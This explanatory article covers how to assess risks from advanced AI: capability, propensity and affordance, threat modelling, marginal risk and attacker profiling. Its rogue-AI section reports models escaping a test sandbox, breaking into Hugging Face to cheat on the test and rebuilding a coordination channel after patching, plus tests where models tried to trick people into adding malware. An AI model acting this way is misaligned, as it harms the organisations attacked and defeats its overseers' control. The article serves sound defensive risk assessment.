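# How to describe what an advanced AI system can do, where its limits lie and how it chooses actions, for risk assessment

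## What a risk assessor needs to know about an AI system

Risk assessment for advanced AI means working out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. AI companies do it before they release a model, and regulators and outside researchers do it to check the companies' conclusions. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models often have abilities that their developers did not foresee, as Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues observed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). Assessors increasingly examine agents, which are AI models that use tools in a loop so that they can take many steps towards completing a task.

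The easiest evidence to get is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Scores have some connection to danger, since a model that cannot write working code is unlikely to break into a bank's computer systems. But a higher score does not necessarily mean greater danger, because it leaves out most of what an assessor needs to know.

A benchmark score is a weak measure even of ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that accuracy on one mix of questions often explains little, because it does not show which ability produced the right answers. It also predicts little about tasks outside that mix. Adding fifty easy questions to the test would raise the score without any change in the model.

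Even a better test of ability would not measure how the system behaves. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. Its assignments are unfair or simply bad because of that bias and not because it lacks skill, since it can find the best solution whenever gender and age play no part.

The score is also the same whether the model answers questions in a chat window or works with a company's email, code and bank account. An assessor therefore needs to know how the system tends to behave and what its surroundings let it do, along with a better account of its abilities. Security analysts make a similar division when they assess people.

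### Two triads

Risk assessors traditionally break a human threat down into capability, intent and opportunity. Capability covers an attacker's skill, knowledge and resources. Intent is what the attacker wants to bring about and how strongly they want it. Opportunity is an opening the attacker can use, such as an unlocked door or a server with a known flaw.

People in quite different fields use the triad. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), takes it from an international mine-action standard and uses it to work out which kind of improvised bomb a clearance team will most likely meet. A SecurityWeek columnist applied the same "Threat Triangle" from physical security to company networks, and noted that a business on the internet, unlike a person in a dangerous region, has no safe place to move to.

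Analysts do not all divide threats into capability, intent and opportunity. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, a paper by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart from the US research organisation MITRE, counts opportunity as part of capability and makes "targeting" the third part, meaning how narrowly and persistently an attacker pursues one victim. It rates each part from one to five. In its worked example, an extremist group is rated three for capability, five for intent and four for targeting. The paper prescribes no weighting, so one organisation might take the highest figure and prepare for a level-five threat, while another takes the lowest and prepares for level three. The triad is therefore a good checklist but a poor way to calculate an overall threat level.

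For AI systems, assessors now use capability, propensity and affordance.

- **Capability** is what a system can do when it tries and is well equipped, with good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time.
- **Propensity** is what a system tends to do when several actions are open to it.
- **Affordance** is what the system's surroundings let it do: the tools, permissions, money and computing power within its reach.

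*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capability as what a subject can do and propensity as what it tends to do.

An invented example illustrates both triads. The owner of a small firm needs someone to prepare bill payments, which the owner then approves. The harm to avoid is money going to the wrong account. In each row of the table, one part changes and the other two stay the same.

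| What changes | A human bookkeeper | An AI agent in the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The bookkeeper learns to forge a supplier's invoice | The owner switches to a newer model that can produce a convincing forgery |
| Intent, or propensity | The bookkeeper falls into debt and decides to steal | An update makes the agent more prone to finish a task than to stop and ask |
| Opportunity, or affordance | The owner hands over the banking password | The owner lets the agent release payments without approval |

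The newer model in the top row adds little danger as long as it has no tendency to forge anything and nobody asks it to. The update in the middle row matters when an invoice arrives with a changed account number. The new agent fills in the number without querying it, as the old one would have done, and the owner might not notice at the approval stage. In the bottom row, the model is the same one that passed its tests last month, but the owner has changed one setting, so a mistake now costs money immediately.

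The triads also differ most in the middle row. The bookkeeper forms an intention, but the agent can do the same damage without any dishonest aim, and an assessor can describe its propensity without settling whether it wants anything. The assessor describes how often the system does a particular thing in a particular kind of situation. Propensity therefore includes faults that nobody would call intentional, such as making up facts. Unlike capability, it has no simple scale from worse to better, since too much caution can spoil a task as surely as too little.

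### Where the AI triad comes from

Shevlane and 20 colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit groups supplied the first two parts in a 2023 paper on extreme risks. They gave as examples tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or a comparable upheaval of the political order. They asked developers to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it has the propensity to apply its capabilities harmfully. They called tests of this propensity "alignment evaluations".

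"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in training, under test or in use) and self-proliferation (breaking out of its environment and keeping copies of itself running). As a rule of thumb, the paper says developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (pursues ends its developers did not intend). Developers then have to show separately that the model behaves well, which the paper says is likely to be harder. For example, a model's statement in a test that it doesn't object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real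 chance to prevent a shutdown.

An appendix to the scheme covers the idea of affordances, although the scheme never uses the word "affordance". It lists nine deployment variables that a developer can adjust after seeing test results, including the number of users, the tools a model can call, the length of the action chains it can carry out and how closely the provider monitors its output.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, treats affordances as a separate category. It defines them as the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to a system, such as internet access. The paper distinguishes a system's "absolute" capabilities, the full range of things it could do, from those it can exercise at present, which depend on its affordances. It therefore recommends that auditors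 should review any proposal to change what a system has access to, even if the model itself stays the same.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) brought all three parts into European regulation in July 2025. The chapter is for companies whose models carry "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to list the risks a model could pose, analyse the nature and sources of each, and use that analysis to decide which are systemic. Four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyber-attack; and harmful manipulation.

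For the analysis of sources, an appendix names "model capabilities, model propensities, model affordances, and contextual factors" as potential sources of systemic risk. That makes four kinds, though the drafters put the last two in a single list. In shortened form the entries are these:

| Heading in the Code | Entries |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | Offensive cyber skills; weapons-related skills; serious infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation and deception; autonomous operation; learning new tasks; long-horizon planning; self-reasoning; evading human oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automating AI research; handling several kinds of media; using tools; controlling physical systems |
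| Propensities (10) | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; harmful use of capabilities; "hallucination" and misinformation; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; lawlessness; power-seeking or harmful resistance to changes of goal; collusion with other AI systems; conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources (13) | Access to tools, computing power and physical systems; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; removable guardrails; exposure to theft; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance of offence and defence; vulnerability of the surroundings; poor explainability; interaction with other AI systems; inappropriate use |

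The entries are only roughly sorted. Unreliable performance is listed as a propensity, though one might expect it under limits of ability. The number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors all fall under a single entry, on offence and defence, among the features of the model's surroundings. The list is useful for deciding where to look, but it is explicitly non-exhaustive and gives no method for combining the entries.

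The chapter applies to model providers, but a model's affordances depend largely on the product that someone later builds around it, which the provider may not know about. The chapter therefore asks providers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs.

The Code remained in use in late 2026. Companies choose whether to rely on it, and following it is not conclusive proof that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's underlying duties are binding, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The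 European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists model safety, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release among the subjects of those requests. In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal interpretation of one of the Code's commitments, with a checklist for companies.

Other documents use the same words differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, defines a capability as an action that the system can carry out with the tools it already has, such as running code, and counts the system's components and design as affordances. Under these definitions, the agent with new payment rights has gained a capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates permissions from affordances.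 A connection to the bank is an affordance, and authority to use it without asking is a permission. This distinction is helpful for designing controls, but when describing a system, permissions can count as affordances because both come from outside the model.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person does with the help of an AI system. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it.

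Definitions of loss of control differ on how bad the situation must be. The European Commission's Code describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be permanent. Stix and colleagues found that other definitions, including the one in the International AI Safety Report, require that there be no clear way to regain control. They suggest three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps expensive, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The wide definition is more practical for an assessor because it includes the small, containable cases that leave evidence to study.

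Misuse and loss of control call for different descriptions. If someone misuses an AI system to shut down a hospital's computers, that person supplies the intent and usually also money, stolen passwords and some knowledge of hospital networks. The system provides what the person lacks. Current systems may not help a novice enough to succeed, and they may add little to what an expert can already do. An assessor therefore can't say how dangerous a model is for misuse without specifying who is using it, and the description has to cover the person and the system together. The system's own propensities matter mostly because they affect whether it goes along with the request, and even that protection fails if the person can remove the model's guardrails.

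In a case of loss of control, nobody has asked for the attack. No human accomplice supplies a missing password or a motive, so the system's own capabilities and affordances have to cover every step, and its propensity takes the place of a person's intent. People may still help without meaning to. Shevlane and colleagues note that a model could outsource tasks to hired workers, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting them more access. The assessor can treat these people as part of the system's setting and does not need to explain why they would want to harm a hospital. The system does not need a hostile goal either, since Stix and colleagues count malfunction as a possible trigger alongside misalignment.

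Real cases can mix the two. For example, someone may give an agent a mildly illegal task and find that it has gone much further than instructed. An assessor then needs both descriptions, one for what the person wanted and one for the agent's further actions, which nobody wanted.

### The order of the work

A risk assessor starts with a threat model, a written account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what each step requires. Without one, the assessor doesn't know which of the Code's fourteen capabilities to test or how well a system would have to perform. The threat model specifies a threat actor, the person, group or AI system treated as the source of harmful action. If the actor is human, the assessor next describes that adversary, because judging how much a system adds requires knowing what the adversary could do without it.

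The assessor then tests the system, both by itself and with people working with it. If the system fails a test, the assessor needs to establish whether it lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. The assessor examines behaviour next, since a tendency to do something matters only where the system is able to do it. After recording capabilities, limits and tendencies, the assessor can compare the system with human adversaries whose record is better known, and only then try to estimate the risk. Few assessments go through these stages without turning back. A surprising test result usually means returning to the threat model and adding a step.

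## Writing the threat model: from a harm back to the steps it requires

It is easier to start a threat model from a harm than from the AI system. There are a limited number of ways to shut down a hospital's computers, and an assessor who works back from the shutdown soon reaches things that any attacker must have, such as a way into the network. An assessor who instead listed a new AI model's skills and imagined bad uses for each would never finish, because a general-purpose model can help a little with almost anything.

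The procedure goes like this:

1. Name the harm. "A cyberattack" is too vague. "A regional hospital cannot open its patient records for a week" is specific enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened.
2. Trace the steps that lead to the harm, asking each time what must have happened just before.
3. State what each step requires in skill, time, money, materials and access.
4. Find the bottlenecks, which are the steps that stop most attempts today.
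5. Choose tests for the bottlenecks, since help with an easy step changes little.

For a biological or chemical weapon, the simplest chain of steps is to acquire the materials, produce the weapon and deliver it. A model that explains textbook chemistry helps with part of the production step at most. If most people who try this fail because they can't get the materials, the explanation does little to help them succeed, and judging the danger by the model's high score on a chemistry test would overstate it.

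AI companies work in much the same way, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models. They usually begin with the worst outcomes they can identify, drawing on expert surveys, workshops and past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread through companies worldwide in 2017. For each outcome, they write a scenario that specifies the threat actor, the weakness the actor exploits, the techniques, the stages and the likely damage. The Forum also advises companies to write down their assumptions, including those about the attacker's tools and skills, so that others can see what the conclusion depends on.

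### A cyberattack in seven stages

For cyberattacks, the assessor can use an existing list of steps, such as the Cyber Kill Chain from the US defence company Lockheed Martin, which divides an attack into seven stages. In the hospital example, the attackers are criminals who want to lock the patient records and demand a ransom.

| Stage | What the attackers do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find out what software the hospital runs and who works there | Time and public information |
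| Weaponisation | Prepare malware suited to those systems | Programming skill, or money to buy the malware |
| Delivery | Get the malware to the hospital, perhaps by email | A message that staff will believe |
| Exploitation | Use a software flaw or a person's mistake to make the malware run | A flaw that the hospital has not fixed |
| Installation | Establish a foothold that survives a restart | A way past the security software |
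| Command and control | Direct the malware from outside | Servers, and traffic that looks ordinary |
| Actions on objectives | Lock the records and demand payment | Knowledge of where the records and backups are |

The table follows the second step of the procedure when read from the bottom up. To lock the records, the criminals have to direct a machine inside the network, which requires a foothold, and so on back to the research they did before anyone at the hospital noticed them. When the seven stages are too coarse, assessors use MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used.

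Defenders find the chain useful because they can stop an attack by blocking any one step. It is also useful for testing an AI system, because a model's ability to write perfect phishing emails does not get the criminals past a hospital's security software.

### Where AI lowers the cost

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ask what each stage of an attack costs the attacker and how far AI could reduce that cost. They argue that this reduction is the main cyber risk from frontier models. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months, and the expense of such work has limited the most advanced attacks to well-funded groups. If a model does the work in a day, many more people can afford it.

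The DeepMind team compares its method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and the team proposes tracking the price of a basket of typical attacks. To choose the attacks, the team studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of real breaches. It settled on seven kinds of attack that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. These include phishing, malware and "zero-day" attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about.

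Next, to find the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. They assumed that a Google specialist of median skill would do the work without AI tools. For each stage, they gave a range of working days and direct expenses, and a second expert either made a separate estimate or commented on the first. The team converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

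Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%. Exploitation, which gets much of the attention in tests of AI models, took about 10%, and installation took 3%. A developer who tests only whether a model can exploit software flaws would therefore miss the stages that take the most resources.

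These figures are fragile, though. The experts put the average cost of the final stage at $525,000, but it falls to $16,500 without one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. All 13 attacks also went ahead, so the figures show where successful attackers would spend their effort but not where others gave up. A Google specialist is also a poor benchmark for a beginner, who may be unable to complete a stage that takes the specialist an afternoon. The assessor therefore has to specify the attacker before calling any stage a bottleneck.

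Once the bottlenecks are known, the testers build a realistic exercise for each one. They measure how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the task on many targets. Rodriguez and colleagues propose combining these measurements into a "cost differential score", but their published results report only solve rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken, solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. Estimating from a solve rate how much money a criminal would save still takes a good deal of judgement.

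### What the system adds

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a system creates compared with what is possible without it. One way to assess it is to ask how much cheaper the system makes an attack. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, applies only to this additional or novel risk. The guidance is voluntary, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no final version after the consultation closed in March 2025.

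NIST gives several reasons why an impressive model may add little risk. Harm often depends on a chain of tasks, and the model may help with only a few of them. Attackers may already have tools that suit them better. Controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than anything a model can explain.

The comparison depends heavily on what the assessor counts as "without the system". If that includes a rival company's model from last month, almost every new release will seem to add very little, even if ten releases together add a great deal. An assessor can guard against this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as a person with a search engine and ordinary software.

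*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), uses the metaphor of a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor reaches it by climbing a ladder whose rungs are things like expertise, money, materials, staff and access. A higher gate is harder to reach, but the harm behind it isn't necessarily worse. Most actors already have some of the rungs, and AI can supply some of the missing ones.

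Some harms require an actor to acquire, produce and deliver a weapon. A novice working alone lacks almost everything these steps require, so better information still leaves them far from completing the steps. A well-equipped laboratory may lack only one piece of expertise, and a model that supplies it could enable the laboratory to complete every step. The same model's marginal risk therefore differs between actors, and the increase may be largest for those who were already close to being able to cause the harm.

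Knowing which rung to look at does not settle whether the system supplies it. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, break that problem into three questions, which give the framework its name:

- Plausibility: can the system do this at all, even once?
- Performance: how well does it do it, and how reliably and cheaply compared with the alternatives?
- Observed use: do people actually use it for this?

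Experts usually test plausibility by trying to make the system do the harmful thing, or something close to it. A single success is enough to show that a threat deserves attention, but people often read more into it. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers and the press took notice, even though the exercise did not compare the chatbot with a search engine. Later studies that did measure the difference gave what Goldstein and Sastry call "a messier picture of the threat".

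Measuring performance requires a comparison, preferably in realistic conditions. In one field experiment, researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators letters written by people and letters written by AI. The legislators replied to the AI letters only slightly less often. An assessor can learn much more about the danger of fake letters from voters from this result than from a score for writing quality. Many other threats can't be tested this way, because nobody can ethically give a propaganda agency a new model to see how the agency uses it.

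Evidence of observed use comes from AI companies' monitoring, journalists and incident databases. Assessors look at who uses the system, for what and how often. The evidence is patchy because people hide misuse, so a lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. For the most severe harms, waiting for a known case would also defeat the purpose of the assessment.

### When the AI system is the threat actor

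The same procedure works when nobody has asked for the harm, but "the AI goes rogue" is as vague a starting point as "a cyberattack". *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types. Sourbut considers that two have already happened and that the other two are still hypothetical but perhaps not far off. In the table below, the middle columns describe each type for use in a threat model, and the last column gives his assessment.

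| Type | What happens | What the system needs | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | The system gets into someone else's computers without permission | A network connection, and skill at hacking or at deceiving people | Has happened |
| Breaking out | The system gets past the barriers its operators put around it | A flaw in the barriers, or a person who opens them | Has happened |
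| Full escape | The system keeps running where its developer cannot stop it | Its own model files, suitable computers, a way to keep using them, and concealment | Hypothetical |
| Infiltration as an insider | The system works against an organisation from a trusted position inside it | Legitimate access, and checks that miss what it is doing | Hypothetical |

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case that combined the first two. According to CSIS, models taking a cybersecurity test found a way out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gained higher privileges and moved between its systems. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, so a threat model that required a hostile goal would have missed this case.

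Some systems already have an internet connection, so they can break into outside systems without first breaking out of the test environment. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol targeted real people and organisations, including by trying to trick people into adding malware to an open-source software project. When a system has this kind of access, the barrier around the test environment is no longer a bottleneck, and the assessor has to look at how well outsiders can resist the system's attacks.

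Some steps that are trivial for a human criminal are obstacles for an AI system. The criminal already has a computer, a legal identity and probably a bank account. A system attempting a full escape would have to obtain computing power and keep it, perhaps by paying for it or stealing it unnoticed. Obtaining it and keeping it belong in the chain as separate steps.

An AI insider doesn't need to deliver malware or find a way into the network, because the organisation using it has given it a login. The likely bottlenecks are the limits on its permissions, the need for a second person's approval and the chance that someone reads the logs. The field of personnel security has long dealt with trusted employees who do harm, but *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI insiders, finds no meaningful exchange between that field and AI.

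Marginal risk also needs a different comparison when an AI system acts on its own, because there may be no human user to compare it with. The sensible comparison is the same job done by an older model, a model with fewer permissions or an employee. Threat models of this kind are still scarce. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked areas of security work by cost-effectiveness. Threat modelling for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure came fifth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for firms that could profit from its recommendations, but the ranking came from the wider group of leaders.

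### How threat models go wrong

The worst mistake is to leave out a pathway, because then nobody tests for it. In the 1980s, as Goldstein and Sastry recall, US government analysts worried that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. That didn't happen, and the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing. One cause of such errors is "mirroring", in which analysts assume that an adversary will use a technology the way they would.

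Workshops and expert discussions are open to the same mistake, since people tend to list dangers they already have in mind. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned these methods but described no systematic way of finding hazards. He proposes using STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method from aviation, rail and other industries where accidents can kill people. It is based on the idea that accidents result from inadequate control and can happen even when every component works as designed.

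The method has four stages. First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are conditions of the system that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, showing the commands each controller sends and the feedback it receives. Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

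The third stage does most to uncover forgotten pathways, because it puts the same four possibilities to every command. Consider again the small firm whose AI agent pays its bills. One of the owner's commands is to suspend the agent's access to the bank:

- The owner does not give the command, and a suspicious payment goes through.
- The owner gives it halfway through a batch, loses track of which bills the agent has paid, and pays some of them twice.
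- The owner gives it too late, after the money has gone.
- The suspension lasts for the wrong length of time, and the agent is back at work before anyone has found the fault.

In the fourth stage, the analysts might find that the owner acts too late because the agent reports its payments only once a week. This scenario involves no attacker or faulty part, so a search for those could easily miss it.

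Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that the same analysis done earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is Google's judgement about its own software, not a trial on a frontier model. STPA also examines only the commands that pass along connections in the analyst's diagram. Before the Hugging Face attack, according to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate their cheating. An analyst who did not know that the models could communicate in this way would have left that connection out of the diagram, and the analysis would have missed it.

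The same episode shows the danger of planning for a single fixed route. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the agents had recreated their communication channel. The Kill Chain can encourage this mistake because it puts the stages in a single sequence, but criminals who can't write malware can buy it, and those with a stolen password can skip several stages. AI also changes which route takes the fewest resources, so attackers may move to one that the assessor had dismissed as too demanding. It helps to use several attack chains, as Rodriguez and colleagues do, and to revise them after new incidents and test results, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

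An assessor can also identify the right steps but be wrong about which one is the bottleneck. For example, an assessor might believe that novices fail to produce a biological weapon mainly because they cannot plan the work. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model were much better at writing a feasible laboratory protocol than people with only the internet. But a trial in which 153 people did the laboratory work found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed it. Testing only written plans would have made the model look more dangerous than it was.

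The trial used models from mid-2025 and its result may not hold for later ones, so it would also be a mistake to stop testing on the assumption that laboratory work will always stop novices. It is safer for the threat model to list each bottleneck with the evidence for it, the date, the models involved and the result that would show the bottleneck no longer holds.

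## Describing the human adversary: skill, resources and choice

Once the threat model includes a human attacker, the assessor has to describe that attacker. Security analysts have frameworks for recording what attackers have done and separate ones for classifying attackers by their skills and resources. They borrow models of choice from economics to explain why an attacker picks one target over another, because neither kind of framework explains this.

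### Records of past attacks

MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of past attackers' methods, divides an attacker's behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the purpose of a step, such as getting into the network, and a technique is a way to achieve it, such as sending a phishing email. When criminals lock a hospital's records for ransom, an analyst files that step under the tactic "Impact" and the technique "Data Encrypted for Impact". Security teams use the entries to imitate a known group in an exercise, or to look for techniques their defences would miss.

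The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz published in 2013, describes every event in an intrusion by four corners: adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. In the hospital case, these are the criminals, their ransomware, the servers they direct it from and the hospital. An analyst who knows one corner can use it to find the others. For example, a server's address might turn up in another hospital's logs, revealing a second victim and perhaps a new piece of malware. The adversary often remains unknown for a long time. The same four corners can describe an intrusion by an AI agent, though the Diamond Model's designers had people in mind.

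Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that both frameworks are retrospective. This suits an investigation, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider people who have not attacked anyone yet. The record of past attacks is also missing many by the most capable attackers. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) reports that many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An assessor who relies on known attacks will therefore underestimate what states can do.

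### RAND's five levels

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND wanted to know how well AI companies must protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's restrictions. The team consulted experts and defined five levels of "operational capacity", each with a rough headcount, duration and budget.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Examples |
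|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
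| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The levels classify operations, so one organisation can appear at several levels. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of addresses is running a level-one operation. An intelligence agency may do most of its work at level four and save level five for a handful of targets. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

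The budgets cover a single operation and leave out what the attacker already has. This matters most for states, which develop tools and access over decades and reuse them. An attack that would cost a newcomer millions may cost a state very little extra.

RAND acknowledges that its scale combines several different things. Level three, for example, includes both a gang of ten professional hackers and a single angry employee, who has far less money and skill but can already open the files. RAND groups them because a company needs a similar level of investment to defend against either, even though some of the measures differ. This grouping works for planning security but less well for judging what an AI model would add, since the gang might want help getting into the network and the employee is already inside.

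Low-level attackers can also succeed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five levels to the theft of AI companies' research ideas. The experts consulted for the paper rated several methods as feasible even at level one, including using exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

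### Six attributes in place of one scale

Zhang's master's capstone at Tsinghua University separates what RAND combined. It rates an attacker on six attributes, each with its own tiers.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through an existing product | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters a model's weights | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
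| Prior domain knowledge | None | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Can plan an approach | Can carry it out and fix problems alone | Has complete mastery and innovates |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | About 4–12 people with an informal leader | 12–30 people with defined roles | 30–100 people under central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
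| Operational infrastructure | What anyone can get | Restricted resources that someone else controls | Purpose-built resources of their own | Large, permanent facilities | No fifth tier |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

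"Technical sophistication" here means skill with AI systems. Skill in hacking or biology counts as domain knowledge, so an excellent virologist whose only experience with AI is using a chatbot would score high on domain knowledge and low on technical sophistication.

Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 each. At the other end, the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million in 2026 prices. Zhang treats the top tier as provisional because there are so few cases.

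The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. For physical attacks, Zhang used records of how long terrorists spent planning. For cyberattacks, the closest substitute was how long intruders were inside a network before being noticed, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources measure different phases of an attack. A group could spend six months preparing and be caught within a day of breaking in.

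A completed profile has one tier for each attribute. Zhang's cyber example is a group of five criminals who want money, much like the people who might attack a hospital. Zhang rates them as follows:

- **Technical sophistication, tier 3:** they can build tools around an AI model.
- **Domain knowledge, tier 2:** they understand the basic concepts but know little about a particular target.
- **Organisation, tier 2:** they have an informal leader.
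- **Infrastructure, tier 3:** they control their own equipment.
- **Money, tier 3:** they have between $50,000 and $1 million.
- **Time, tier 2:** they want results within a week.

Zhang suggests that a model would help this group most by filling gaps in its knowledge, so a test should measure whether the model speeds up research on a target. Zhang's other example is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone and has almost no money. This person already has most of the relevant knowledge, so a test should measure whether the model helps with planning. An assessor who described both as "moderately capable" might use the same test for both. The profile also affects whom researchers should recruit for trials that measure how much a model helps people.

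Zhang's ratings do not always match the descriptions of the attackers. Zhang calls the criminals' AI skills "intermediate", the name of tier 2, and says that they rent their infrastructure, although tier 3 is for attackers who own and control it. There is a similar mismatch for the microbiologist. The ratings are therefore less precise than they look, and if even the scale's designer applies it inconsistently, two analysts working separately may well disagree. Zhang checked the taxonomy against a published list of criteria but did not test whether different people would give the same ratings.

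### The attackers in companies' safety policies

Zhang also examined the safety policies of the twelve frontier developers that had published one by 21 April 2026, and copied out every description of an attacker in two areas. One was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other was offensive cyber operations. The descriptions differ in what they specify:

- Magic, a company that builds coding models, describes a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing.
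- OpenAI's policy on biological and chemical threats describes "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It specifies their skill but not their money or time.
- Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" when it discusses weapons, without giving figures or saying what they know.

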